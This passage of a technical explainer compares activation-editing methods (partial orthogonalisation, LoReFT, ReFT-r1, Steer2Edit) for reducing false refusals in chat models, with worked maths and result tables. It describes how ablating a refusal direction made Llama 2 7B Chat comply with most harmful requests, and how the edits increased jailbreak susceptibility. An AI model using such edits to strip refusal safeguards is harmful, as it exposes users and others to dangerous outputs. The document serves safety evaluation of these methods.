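At λ = 0 nothing changes, and the edit is the plain ablation of w that made Llama 2 7B Chat comply with so many harmful prompts. At λ = 1 the two vectors become fully orthogonal. In the example, w′ becomes (0, 0.6) and then (0, 1) after division by its length. Ablating it cannot change how much of v a hidden state contains, as the dot product with v shows:

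vᵀ(h − w′w′ᵀh) = vᵀh − (vᵀw′)(w′ᵀh) = vᵀh

The last step holds because vᵀw′ = 0. The result applies to every hidden state, for any prompt, but only to the component along v at the point of the edit. As with LoReFT, the edit can affect later layers, here by changing how much of v they write.

The guarantee also covers only the direction v, which the developer measured using plainly worded harmful requests. The model might refuse disguised requests through other directions, and Goyal and Daumé later found that models became easier to jailbreak after this edit.

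### What λ trades

Full orthogonalisation completely protects v, but it also limits how much of the false-refusal signal the edit can remove. The table uses the same v and w as before and shows what share of the signal survives the ablation in each of two hidden states. One lies wholly along v, like a harmful request reduced to its refusal signal, and the other lies wholly along w.

| λ | Component along v that the true-refusal state keeps | Component along w that the false-refusal state keeps |
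|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 78% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 38% |
| 1 | 100% | 64% |

A developer wants the first percentage to be high and the second to be low, but no λ achieves both when the vectors are this close together. At λ = 1, the false-refusal state (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0), which keeps most of its original signal and now points in the same direction as a true refusal.

Whether the model still refuses depends on how later layers respond to what remains. Suppose, for illustration, that they produce a refusal whenever the two numbers in the hidden state add to more than 0.5.

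| Edit | Sum for the true-refusal state | Sum for the false-refusal state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.40 | Refuses both |
| λ = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Refuses both |
| λ = 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.44 | Refuses only the harmful request |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.17 | Answers both |
| λ = 0 | −0.12 | 0.00 | Answers both |

In this example, λ = 0.8 gives the desired result, while full orthogonalisation is too cautious and plain ablation too permissive. If the threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.5, only λ = 1 would give the desired result among the settings in the table. Real layers don't add up two numbers, but a developer still can't work out which λ to use from the geometry, because the answer depends on how much of the refusal signal the model needs to refuse.

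The example also shows that the component along v is an incomplete measure of safety. At λ = 0.6, the true-refusal state keeps 78% of this component but still falls below the threshold. The ablation also changes the state's second coordinate from 0 to −0.42, because w′ is not orthogonal to v and subtracting a multiple of w′ changes both coordinates.

The effect of a given λ depends on the overlap between the two vectors as well. If c is their dot product, a hidden state along v keeps this share of its v component:

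share kept = (1 − c²) / ((1 − λ)²c² + 1 − c²)

With λ = 0.8, the share is 93% when c = 0.8 and 73% when c = 0.95. With c = 0.3, even plain ablation leaves 91%. A value of λ that works for one model may therefore be too low or needlessly high for another.

A very large overlap between v and w also amplifies errors. When c = 0.98, the part of w orthogonal to v has a length of only 0.2, so rescaling it to unit length multiplies any error in it by five. If that part comes more from the choice of prompts than from false refusal, the ablation will remove the wrong direction.

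Wang and colleagues illustrate the role of λ with a prompt about preparing fish. Developers could reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be here, since a cook wants instructions, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant may want it to hold back or add a warning. A lower λ removes more of the refusal signal, so the model keeps less of its original caution and is more likely to answer directly. Developers can adjust this by changing λ and recomputing w′, without collecting new data.

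### Why not just ablate less?

A developer who finds plain ablation too permissive could keep w as it is and remove only part of the component along it. Wang and colleagues offer the strength of the removal as a second way to adjust how much a model refuses. With β for the strength, the edit becomes

h − βwwᵀh

where β = 1 is full ablation and β = 0 leaves the hidden state unchanged.

Lowering the edit strength β shrinks the edit without changing its direction, so it protects true refusals only by leaving false refusals in place too. Keeping 78% of the true-refusal state's v component in the example would require a β of about 0.35, which would leave 65% of the false-refusal signal. Partial orthogonalisation with λ = 0.6 turns the ablated direction away from v, so it protects the true-refusal state equally well on this measure while leaving only 18% of the false-refusal signal.

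The comparison may favour λ more than a test on a real model would, because it assumes that v and w accurately describe true and false refusal. In practice, both are estimates from a limited number of prompts.

### Choosing the vector

Wang and colleagues chose w from candidates at different layers and token positions, using a filter that discards any whose removal changes the model's output too much.

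The usual measure of such a change is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to the next token:

KL = Σ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, q(t) is the edited model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical. If only two tokens were possible and the edit changed their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be about 0.04. If the edit changed them to 0.5 and 0.5 instead, it would be about 0.37.

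Partial orthogonalisation subtracts the shared component, which protects refusals of harmful requests. It doesn't prevent the damage caused by a candidate that also encodes something else, such as sentence structure, but a filter on output change can catch that candidate. Passing the filter doesn't show that the edited model is safe, because an edit may weaken the model's refusals while barely changing its answers to ordinary questions.

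After choosing w′, the developer can fold its ablation into the model's weights, so the edit adds no computation when the model runs.

### Ablation and addition

Wang and colleagues compared ablating the false-refusal direction with adding the true-refusal vector v, which pushes the model towards refusing. Only adding v reduced the model's general ability.

The geometry suggests why. Suppose an arithmetic question has the hidden state h = (0.2, 0.1, 5), where the third number encodes something about arithmetic and the first two are the refusal coordinates from the earlier examples, both close to zero. Ablating w′ with λ = 0.6 changes h to about (0.11, −0.06, 5), a move of length 0.18. Adding v changes it to (1.2, 0.1, 5), a move of length 1, which is the same distance it would move the hidden state of a question about weapons. The harmless arithmetic question then has a larger component along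 v than the true-refusal state in the earlier table had. Under the invented rule, with its refusal threshold of 0.5, the model would now refuse to answer it.

Ablation changes the arithmetic question less here because its hidden state has only a small component along the ablated direction. In a real model, ordinary prompts can have a substantial component along a direction that separates two sets of prompts, and later layers may depend on that component. Ablation would then disrupt ordinary prompts too, which is one reason to check how much a candidate changes the model's output before using it.

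The result agrees with the arithmetic tests by Bao and colleagues, in which adding a steering vector to every token did severe damage. But they trained their vectors to introduce unrelated concepts, so the two experiments differ in more than the type of edit.

### Results on five chat models

Wang and colleagues tested their method on five chat models. After the edit, the models answered more of the harmless prompts that look harmful, and their general abilities, measured by MMLU accuracy and perplexity, stayed about the same. They still complied with harmful prompts far less often than Llama 2 7B Chat had after plain ablation.

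Compliance with harmful prompts did rise slightly in some models, however, and the test used only 128 such prompts, so each one accounts for 0.8 percentage points. If a model complies with 3 of the 128, the 95% confidence interval for its true compliance rate runs from about 0.5% to 7%. If an edit only turns refusals into compliance, at least six prompts (4.7 points) must change before the difference is significant at the 5% level in a standard paired test. A test of this size can easily detect a rise like the one from 2.3% to 46.1%, but it could miss a doubling of a low compliance rate, which could matter to a developer with millions of users.

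Two of the paper's tables give different values for what should be the same Llama 2 7B Chat results. The effect of orthogonalisation on this model is large enough that the main finding still holds, but the discrepancy makes small differences between settings hard to interpret.

### An independent test on newer models

Goyal and Daumé applied partial orthogonalisation to four newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took pseudo-harmful prompts from PHTest, harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and everyday instructions from Alpaca. They used 256 examples for training, 100 for validation and 500 for each evaluation.

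Their edit is narrower than the original. They ablated the direction at only one layer and one token position because they expected a targeted edit to disturb other behaviour less. They chose the layer and position by searching over all layers and the last five tokens. Later layers can write the direction back, so this edit might also remove less of the refusal signal than ablation at every layer.

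The table shows results before and after the edit. Compliance is the share of harmless prompts that the model answered without a stock refusal. Safety is 1 minus the harm score that Llama Guard 2 gave to the model's responses to plainly worded harmful requests. None of the training prompts came from OR-Bench, so the results on its hard subset show whether the edit works on a new collection.

| Model | Compliance, PHTest (%) | Compliance, OR-Bench hard (%) | Safety, plain harmful requests (%) |
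|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 43 → 100 | 97 → 94 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 52 → 87 | 88 → 93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 64 → 92 | 95 → 96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 35 → 55 | 92 → 96 |

Compliance with harmless prompts rose on both benchmarks in all four models. Safety fell in only one model, by a statistically insignificant 3 points. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2 points and GSM8K accuracy by at most 4. These results support the original claim on models that Wang and colleagues did not design the method for, at least when harmful requests are undisguised.

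The 100% score for Llama 3.1 8B is surprising because no other steering method in the same comparison took that model above 75% on OR-Bench. Scoring compliance by the absence of refusal phrases can also count evasive or useless answers as compliant. The larger Llama model gained 9 points on PHTest and the smaller one gained 28, mainly because the larger one already answered most of those prompts.

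It is not entirely clear how Goyal and Daumé computed w′. Their description of the method gives no value for λ, and their printed formula multiplies v by wᵀw instead of vᵀw. For unit vectors, wᵀw is always 1, so this formula would subtract λv regardless of how much the two vectors overlap. With the vectors from the earlier examples and λ = 1, it would give (−0.2, 0.6), which is not orthogonal to v. The surrounding text describes an ordinary orthogonal projection, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiment.

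### Beyond refusal

The calculation is not specific to refusal. A developer needs one direction for the behaviour to remove and another for the behaviour to keep. Goyal and Daumé also used the method on questions where a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In one example, the altered passage states that Duke won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, which Arkansas won. The model should answer from the passage when there is one and from its own knowledge otherwise.

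After the edit, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer to 55% of such questions, up from 35%, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave it to 80%, up from 55%. The gains were smaller for Llama 3.2 3B (15 points) and Gemma 2 2B (8 points). Without a passage, the four models' accuracy changed by between −3 and +5 points. In this second setting too, the edit therefore changed the intended behaviour and largely preserved the behaviour it was meant to keep, again under ordinary test conditions.

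### Is one direction enough?

Partial orthogonalisation represents each kind of refusal with a single vector. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) questions whether one vector is enough for false refusals. It applies principal component analysis to hidden states from refused prompts. This method finds the direction along which the hidden states vary most, then the orthogonal direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The paper reports how many directions were needed to account for 80% of the variation at each layer.

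Hidden states from false refusals needed substantially more directions to capture their variation than those from refusals of harmful requests, and the gap persisted through the middle layers. For harmful requests, more of the variation lay along the first direction. The study concludes that a small set of directions may miss part of the false-refusal signal and that ablating only a few directions may target the wrong ones.

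That is a reason for caution about w, but variation among hidden states need not affect the output. Harmless prompts that look harmful cover very different subjects, from computer processes to bedroom lights, and their hidden states may vary because the subjects do. The model could still use only one or two directions to decide whether to refuse. Wang and colleagues, and Goyal and Daumé, prevented many false refusals by removing one direction, though some remained in most of the tests on newer models. On OR-Bench, Gemma 2 2B still declined 45% of the harmless prompts.

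The behaviour to be kept may also need more than one direction. The formula extends easily to this case. If the columns of a matrix V are orthonormal directions that together describe true refusal, P = VVᵀ projects onto the subspace they span, and the subtraction becomes

w′ = w − λPw

With one column, this is the original formula. With more columns and λ = 1, ablating w′ does not change a hidden state's components along any of them at the point of the edit. However, each additional direction can remove more of w, leaving less to ablate.

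*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of projection while finetuning a model to give helpful answers to prompts it used to refuse wrongly. The projection removes the part of a training update that lies in a refusal subspace. The paper proves that the projected update can increase the model's preference for refusing over answering by less than the same update without the projection, provided the gradients meet a condition that researchers can check. The proof uses a first-order approximation, so it applies to small training steps, and it concerns changes to weights, which affect hidden states only indirectly.

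## Is editing hidden states more selective than full finetuning?

Editing hidden states is more selective than full finetuning if it changes unrelated behaviour less for the same effect on the target. The few direct comparisons suggest that LoReFT has milder side effects than full finetuning, but no clear advantage over LoRA. It is not obvious that editing hidden states should be more selective, because a developer can apply the same kind of projection to a hidden state or to a training update for the weights. The usual arguments that it is more selective each hold only in part. They are that the original weights stay frozen, that the edit touches few dimensions, layers and tokens, that it needs few parameters and examples, and that a developer can inspect what it targets.

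### Frozen weights and an off switch

Because LoReFT and ReFT-r1 leave the weights frozen, a developer can switch the edit off at any time or apply it only for some users. Full finetuning allows this only if the developer stores both versions of the model. A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 13 gigabytes, while a LoReFT edit with 2.1 million numbers takes up about 4 megabytes. A developer can also switch LoRA on and off this way, as long as its matrices haven't been merged into the weights.

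The off switch limits how long side effects last and whom they reach, but neither it nor freezing the weights makes them smaller while the edit is on. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) measured safety after four kinds of parameter-efficient finetuning. Two of them, prompt tuning and P-tuning, train extra vectors for the model's input and leave all the weights unchanged. P-tuning made the models less safe in all 11 categories of harm, and prompt tuning did so in seven. LoRA and IA³ each improved safety in six categories, and IA³ usually produced the larger gains. IA³ multiplies some of the model's internal activations by learned factors, which makes it the closest of the four to representation finetuning. The study is therefore somewhat encouraging for editing activations, but it doesn't support the idea that freezing the weights keeps a model safe.

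### Few dimensions, layers and tokens

Later layers can spread the effect of a LoReFT edit to directions outside its subspace. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds 4 × max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 2) to the third number of the hidden state. For h = (1, 0.5, 3), the neuron adds nothing, because h₁ + h₂ is only 1.5. If an edit raises the first number by 1, the sum becomes 2.5, the neuron adds 2, and the third number rises from 3 to 5. The same edit to (0, 0.5, 3) would not change the third number, because the sum would reach only 1.5. An edit can therefore have no side effect on one prompt and a side effect larger than the edit on another.

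Experiments on real models also show that narrow edits spread. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models and tracked 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour often changed many others, and the researchers could predict which way the others would change by passing the steering direction through a learned approximation of the later layers.

Restricting an edit to one dimension also does little to restrict what it can make a model do, provided that the edit's strength can vary with context. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered models along one fixed direction per layer but trained the strength to depend on the hidden state. On 11 tasks, such as answering programming questions in C++ or translating into Chinese and French without being told to, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 86.5% with well-chosen directions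 and 72.4% with random ones. When the edit could change only one of the 3,584 coordinates in each layer, the model averaged 64.0%. Random directions with a fixed strength reached only about 32%.

LoRA's changes are also low-dimensional. If a developer applies rank-8 LoRA to a matrix that writes to the hidden state, everything LoRA adds to that matrix's output lies in a subspace of at most eight dimensions. So having low-dimensional changes distinguishes LoReFT from full finetuning, which has no such limit, but not from LoRA.

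The ability to choose which tokens to edit is more distinctive, since a changed weight matrix acts on every token. Bao and colleagues found that editing only four prompt tokens preserved far more arithmetic ability than editing all of them. Editing fewer tokens can therefore reduce side effects, but it doesn't limit how large they can be, since a one-token edit was enough to make LLaMA 7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

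### Few parameters and examples

Parameter count measures how much a developer has to train and store, not how much an edit changes the model's behaviour. Two steering vectors with norms of 1 and 1,000 have the same number of parameters but can have very different effects. The true-refusal vector in Llama 2 7B Chat has only 4,096 numbers, none of them trained by gradient descent, yet when Wang and colleagues ablated it, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 93.0%.

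Training few parameters on harmless data does not guarantee safety either. *SaLoRA* (2025) reports that LoRA and two of its variants weakened the safety of every model tested, even when the training set contained nothing harmful. One of these models was Llama 2 7B Chat, trained on commonsense questions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists possible explanations, including that safety training is brittle to begin with. *ReFT* trained LoReFT on a larger collection of commonsense questions but did not test safety afterwards, so its results don't show whether LoReFT avoids the problem.

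Using few examples is convenient but can make the edit less selective. Ten examples of a desired response contain little information about what the model should keep doing on other prompts, and any accidental feature they share can become part of the edit.

### A target that can be inspected

A developer can examine a steering vector directly, for instance by checking which texts produce hidden states with a large component along it. If the vector corresponds to a recognisable concept, the developer may notice before deployment that it includes something unwanted. Full finetuning is harder to check this way because it spreads its changes over billions of weights.

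Hsu and colleagues tested whether directions learned by finetuning have this property. They trained rank-one versions of LoRA and DiReFT, then checked how well each learned direction separated prompts with the relevant concept from prompts without it. The table shows the accuracy, averaged over all layers and tasks, as a range across four models.

| Source of the direction | Detection accuracy (%) |
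|---|---|
| Probe trained to detect the concept | 93–97 |
| LoRA | 70–74 |
| DiReFT | 68–74 |
| Random | 66–68 |

The DiReFT directions steered the models well but were barely better than random ones at detecting what they steered towards. The test may be a little unfair to both finetuning methods, because it used the direction each method writes to the hidden state. DiReFT also reads from a direction, W₁, which sets the strength of the edit and might be a better detector. ReFT-r1, whose training includes a detection step, did about as well as a probe at detection in AxBench.

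Partial orthogonalisation starts from averages over labelled prompts, so a developer knows more about its direction at the start. Even so, ablating the "false refusal" vector also weakened true refusals, which the label did not indicate.

### Ablation is also a weight edit

For ablation, the contrast between editing hidden states and editing weights is only one of form. Attention and feedforward networks each pass their result through a final weight matrix W before adding it to the hidden state. If x is the input to that matrix, the output is Wx, and ablating the direction ŵ from it gives

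Wx − ŵŵᵀWx = (W − ŵŵᵀW)x

A developer can therefore replace W with W′ = W − ŵŵᵀW and run the model normally. Wang and colleagues incorporate their edit into the weights this way.

For example, take ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), x = (1, 0) and a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The output Wx is (2, 1), and ablation changes it to (0.8, −0.6). To edit the matrix instead, the developer first computes ŵᵀW = (2, 3). Multiplying this row by 0.6 and by 0.8 gives the rows of ŵŵᵀW, which are (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting them from the rows of W leaves a matrix with rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). Multiplying this matrix by x also gives (0.8, −0.6).

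The two edits match over the whole model because a hidden state is a running sum, so if no term has a component along ŵ, the sum has none either. For an exact match, the developer must also project ŵ out of the embedding matrix, which supplies the first term, and out of any bias terms.

The change to each matrix, −ŵ(ŵᵀW), is a column multiplied by a row, which is the form of a rank-one LoRA update. Full finetuning could in principle arrive at the same weights. Yet in Llama 2 7B, ablating one direction changes nearly all of the weights in the matrices that write to the hidden state, which hold roughly 2 billion of the model's 6.7 billion weights. The number of altered weights, like the number of trained parameters, is therefore a poor guide to side effects.

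Once a developer has built an edit into the weights, they can't simply switch it off, and later training can change it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) embedded two such edits in several models. One cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and the other shortened responses from 108 tokens to 61. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, responses from the edited models were still short, at 59 tokens, compared with 96 for unedited models given the same training. Supervised finetuning partly restored the original behaviour, and restored more of it when the training data opposed the edit.

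An edit can be folded into the weights only if it treats every token alike. LoReFT usually edits only a few prompt tokens, so no single replacement matrix could reproduce its effect. Applying LoReFT to all tokens would not help, because it edits the residual stream, which includes everything earlier layers added and, as *ReFT* notes, has no weights to merge the edit into. The version of partial orthogonalisation that Goyal and Daumé tested, which ablates at one layer and one token position, is not equivalent to a weight edit either.

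### Side effects at a similar effect on the target

A fair test of selectivity compares methods that have the same effect on the target, because almost any method looks harmless if it is weak enough. Such tests seem to be rare, and *ReFT* includes none for representation finetuning. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of methods for adapting models, rates representation finetuning well for specificity because a developer can choose which layers and positions to edit, which is a reason to expect specificity but does not measure it. Evidence on forgetting is equally limited. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) describes the method's potential for learning a series of tasks without losing earlier skills as still unexplored.

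Wang and colleagues found that partial orthogonalisation changed general ability by less than one point, but they did not compare it with full finetuning or LoRA. The only training-based method they compared it with was DRO, which trains a safety prompt rather than the model. After the edit, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 85.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and complied with 0% of its unsafe ones, compared with 58.5% and 1.5% with DRO. Wang and colleagues copied the DRO scores from another paper.

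*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched test of LoReFT. It compares 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B using AxBench's steering task, which scores each response from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The table shows how these scores changed from those of the unedited 2B model. The last column repeats the relevance test with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

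| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of relevance, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Full finetuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Difference in means (added) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

LoReFT and full finetuning had almost the same effect on the target, but the drop in relevance was about 60% larger with full finetuning. This is the best available evidence that LoReFT is the more selective of the two. Its serious weakness is that full finetuning took so much compute that its results cover only 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods, and those 13 may have been unusually hard or easy.

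LoReFT has no visible advantage over LoRA. It gained 0.13 more on the concept but lost 0.12 more relevance, so it could be making the same trade-off to a greater degree. The relevance lost per unit of concept gain was 0.35 for LoReFT, 0.28 for LoRA and 0.58 for full finetuning, although side effects need not grow in proportion to the gain. LoRA also kept more of its overall improvement in other languages, at 92% compared with 79% for LoReFT. ReFT-r1 did worse than LoRA on every measure in the table except the loss of relevance in English, which was about the same despite a much smaller gain.

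LoReFT and full finetuning had similar effects on the target partly by chance, because Yang and colleagues set each adjustable method to the strength with the best overall score. They also varied the strengths and plotted the effect on the target against the average of 11 side effects, which covered knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusals, jailbreaks, relevance and fluency. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target. On both models, every steering method that had a larger effect than prompting also had more side effects. The strongest steering method raised the concept score by 1.30 on the 9B model, while the 11 measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

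Methods that learn their edit by gradient descent generally had a better trade-off than those that compute it from averages. This result may not apply to partial orthogonalisation, because Yang and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector to the hidden states instead of ablating it, and Wang and colleagues had found ablation less damaging.

### Does it matter where the edit is?

LoReFT and LoRA normally differ in rank, layers and tokens, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of editing hidden states. Hsu and colleagues came closer by giving DiReFT and LoRA the same rank of one, applying both at every layer and every token, and training both on the same 10 examples per task. In this setup, both methods add a multiple of one learned direction to the hidden state. DiReFT computes the multiple from the hidden state, and LoRA from the values inside the feedforward network.

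Neither DiReFT nor LoRA was consistently better at learning the target. DiReFT had the higher average accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B (84.9% against 77.9%) and Llama 3.2 1B (65.1% against 62.4%), while LoRA did better on Llama 3.1 8B (82.9% against 73.7%) and Qwen2.5 7B (78.8% against 76.8%).

The researchers then steered models towards a single task, such as step-by-step arithmetic or refusing toxic requests, and tested them on all 11. Both DiReFT and LoRA caused severe drops on some tasks, and the size of the drops depended strongly on the target task. Scores on broad tests of instruction following hardly changed, while scores on narrower tests sometimes fell a long way, so a developer who checks only a general benchmark could miss most of the damage. The comparison used 50 prompts per task, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points around a score of 80%, and it did not ensure that the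 methods had equal effects on the target task. The results give no sign that acting on the hidden state makes an edit selective.

Low-rank weight changes can also preserve abilities that full finetuning damages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) trained Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning. Full finetuning cut the model's score on tests that require written-out reasoning from 0.458 to 0.222, while a LoRA run ended at 0.467. The two runs used different numerical precision, so rank may not be the only cause. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA made reasoning models safer without reducing their reasoning performance, which earlier safety training often reduced. If low rank explains these results, some of LoReFT's advantage over full finetuning may also come from its low rank rather than from editing hidden states.

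### Steer2Edit: turning a steering vector into weight edits

Weight edits can be more selective than steering. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a steering vector to decide which parts of a model to change. They argue that adding a vector to the hidden state affects all parts of the model uniformly, although a small share of its attention heads and feedforward neurons may be responsible for the behaviour being steered.

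The method requires no gradient descent. It first computes a difference in means for each layer, separately for attention and the feedforward network, and then treats every head and neuron as a component with its own output weights W.

1. It computes the cosine g between the steering vector v and the component's output for its average input. A positive g means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative one that it pushes against it.
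2. It converts g into an edit strength, s = sign(g) × max(|g| − τ, 0) / c. The threshold τ leaves weakly related components alone, and c controls the overall size of the edits.
3. It replaces W with W + s v̂k̂ᵀ. Here v̂ is v divided by its length, and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ divided by its length. This choice of k̂ makes the edit strongest on inputs for which the component already writes most along v̂.

With τ = 0.2 and c = 0.3, a component with g = 0.5 gets a strength of 1, which reinforces it. A component with g = −0.35 gets a strength of −0.5, which weakens its effect against the behaviour. A component with g = 0.1 does not change.

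The update is closely related to ablation. Substituting the definition of k̂ gives s v̂v̂ᵀW / ‖Wᵀv̂‖, where the double bars denote length. If s were −‖Wᵀv̂‖ for every component, the update would be −v̂v̂ᵀW, which is ablation applied to the weights. Ablation removes the direction from everything that writes to the hidden state, whereas Steer2Edit sets a separate strength for each component and leaves many unedited.

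The researchers compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods, over a range of strengths, on three goals: resisting jailbreaks, preferring true answers to false ones, and reasoning in fewer words. For jailbreaks, they measured how often Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B refused under two automated attacks, along with the models' average accuracy on arithmetic, programming and commonsense questions. At matched accuracy on the unrelated questions, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. One of the steering methods did about as well on safety in Mistral 7B, but not on the other two goals.

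The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over feedforward neurons in many layers. A developer can see this from the edit strengths, so weight edits can be inspected too. The three steering methods in Sun and colleagues' main comparison all push hidden states towards a behaviour. None ablates a direction or trains a ReFT edit, so the gains show that choosing components carefully helps, but they do not show that Steer2Edit is more selective than partial orthogonalisation or LoReFT.

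## What side effects appear when the two methods are compared?

Goyal and Daumé tested partial orthogonalisation and ReFT-r1 on the same models and prompts. Both methods made models refuse fewer harmless requests, and neither did much damage to general knowledge, arithmetic or the refusal of plainly worded harmful requests. But both made every model easier to jailbreak. The largest loss on jailbreak prompts was 25 points on a safety scale of 0 to 100, in a model that lost only 3 points on plainly worded harmful requests.

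### Three kinds of specificity

An edit is effective if it changes the behaviour a developer wants to change. It is specific if it changes only that behaviour. Goyal and Daumé, who presented their study at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026, divide specificity into three kinds:

- **General specificity** means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.
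- **Control specificity** means that the edit preserves a closely related behaviour. When the aim is to reduce false refusals, this is the refusal of harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity** means that the edit preserves the related behaviour when the inputs change, for example when someone adds a jailbreak to a harmful request.

They measure each kind as a difference between two scores:

Δ = score of the edited model − score of the original model

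Higher scores are better on every test, so a negative Δ indicates a side effect. If accuracy on MMLU falls from 55% to 54%, Δ is −0.01.

An edit has robust specificity if it preserves the behaviour it should leave unchanged, even on new prompts. The more common question is whether the edit's intended effect carries over to new prompts. An edit learned from PHTest prompts generalises well in this sense if it also reduces false refusals on OR-Bench, but it could still lack robust specificity.

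Goyal and Daumé checked which kinds of specificity 12 earlier papers on steering had tested. Eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity. They mistakenly list partial orthogonalisation as tested only for control specificity. Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity and accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and they used a second collection of harmful requests that had not been used to compute the vectors. Those requests were undisguised, however, so Goyal and Daumé are right about the gap in testing for jailbreaks.

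### How the experiment worked

The four models were the same as in the earlier results, all versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Besides ReFT-r1 and partial orthogonalisation, Goyal and Daumé tested three other methods, which all add a fixed vector to the hidden state. The first uses the difference in means, and the second uses the weights of a linear probe. The third, the supervised steering vector, learns its vector by gradient descent, as ReFT-r1 does, but uses only the language-modelling loss.

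ReFT-r1 and these three methods learned from positive and negative examples. The positive examples paired helpful answers with both ordinary harmless prompts and pseudo-harmful prompts (harmless ones that look harmful). The negative examples paired pseudo-harmful prompts with refusals.

A vector learned from these examples might make the model comply with everything, because none of the examples contains a harmful request. Partial orthogonalisation is partly protected against this because it subtracts the overlap with true refusal. To make the comparison fairer, Goyal and Daumé trained a second version of each of the other four methods, adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the positive examples. They call this version "with explicit control" and use it for their main results. They did not add harmful requests with harmful answers as negative examples, to avoid the risk of teaching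 the models anything dangerous.

For each method and model, they then chose the layer, the token position and, for the methods that add a vector, the strength. They picked the setting with the highest value of

compliance with pseudo-harmful prompts − compliance with harmful prompts

on 100 validation examples. For instance, a setting at which the model answers 90% of the pseudo-harmful prompts and 5% of the harmful ones scores 85 points. It beats a setting with 95% and 12%, which scores 83. The harmful prompts in this step contained no jailbreaks, so the choice could not take account of any weakness to them.

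For the jailbreak test, the researchers took 25 prefixes from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts found in real use, and placed each before 100 harmful requests, giving 2,500 prompts. They scored the responses as they did for plain requests. All results are averages over three runs.

### Which versions of the methods they tested

The results for representation finetuning come from ReFT-r1, not LoReFT. LoReFT's edit depends on the hidden state, so LoReFT could learn to treat a disguised harmful request differently from a harmless one if its training examples favoured doing so. LoReFT was also the stronger method in the AxBench steering test by Wu and colleagues, and stronger edits often have larger side effects. The experiment does not show which of these differences would have the larger effect.

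Goyal and Daumé also applied both methods more narrowly than the methods' inventors did, at a single layer and token position. They describe this as the most common choice in earlier work and cite Wang and colleagues as an example, although Wang and colleagues describe ablation at every layer and token. The original, wider ablation might remove more of what a model uses to resist jailbreaks, but these results don't show whether it does.

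The two studies also compute the false-refusal vector from different prompts. Wang and colleagues used prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench and kept only those the model leaned towards refusing. They report that a difficult set like this did the least harm to true refusals in early trials. Goyal and Daumé used PHTest, and their formula averages over the whole set of pseudo-harmful prompts. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B already answered 84% of the PHTest prompts in the evaluation. If the training prompts were similar and unfiltered, the vector for these models came mostly from prompts they did not refuse, so it may partly represent whether a prompt looks harmful rather than whether the model refuses it.

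### General ability and ordinary refusals

The table shows how each edit changed the scores, in percentage points except for perplexity.

| Model | Method | Compliance, PHTest | Compliance, OR-Bench hard | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity | Safety, plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | +3 | +6 | +0.07 | −3 |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −1 | +2 | +0.17 | −3 |
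| Qwen 2.5 7B | ReFT-r1 | +10 | +38 | −1 | −3 | +0.64 | −3 |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | +7 | +35 | −2 | −2 | +0.67 | +5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReFT-r1 | +28 | +24 | −4 | +1 | 0.00 | −7 |
| | Partial orthogonalisation | +28 | +28 | +2 | +4 | −0.02 | +1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReFT-r1 | +15 | +18 | 0 | 0 | +0.19 | +4 |
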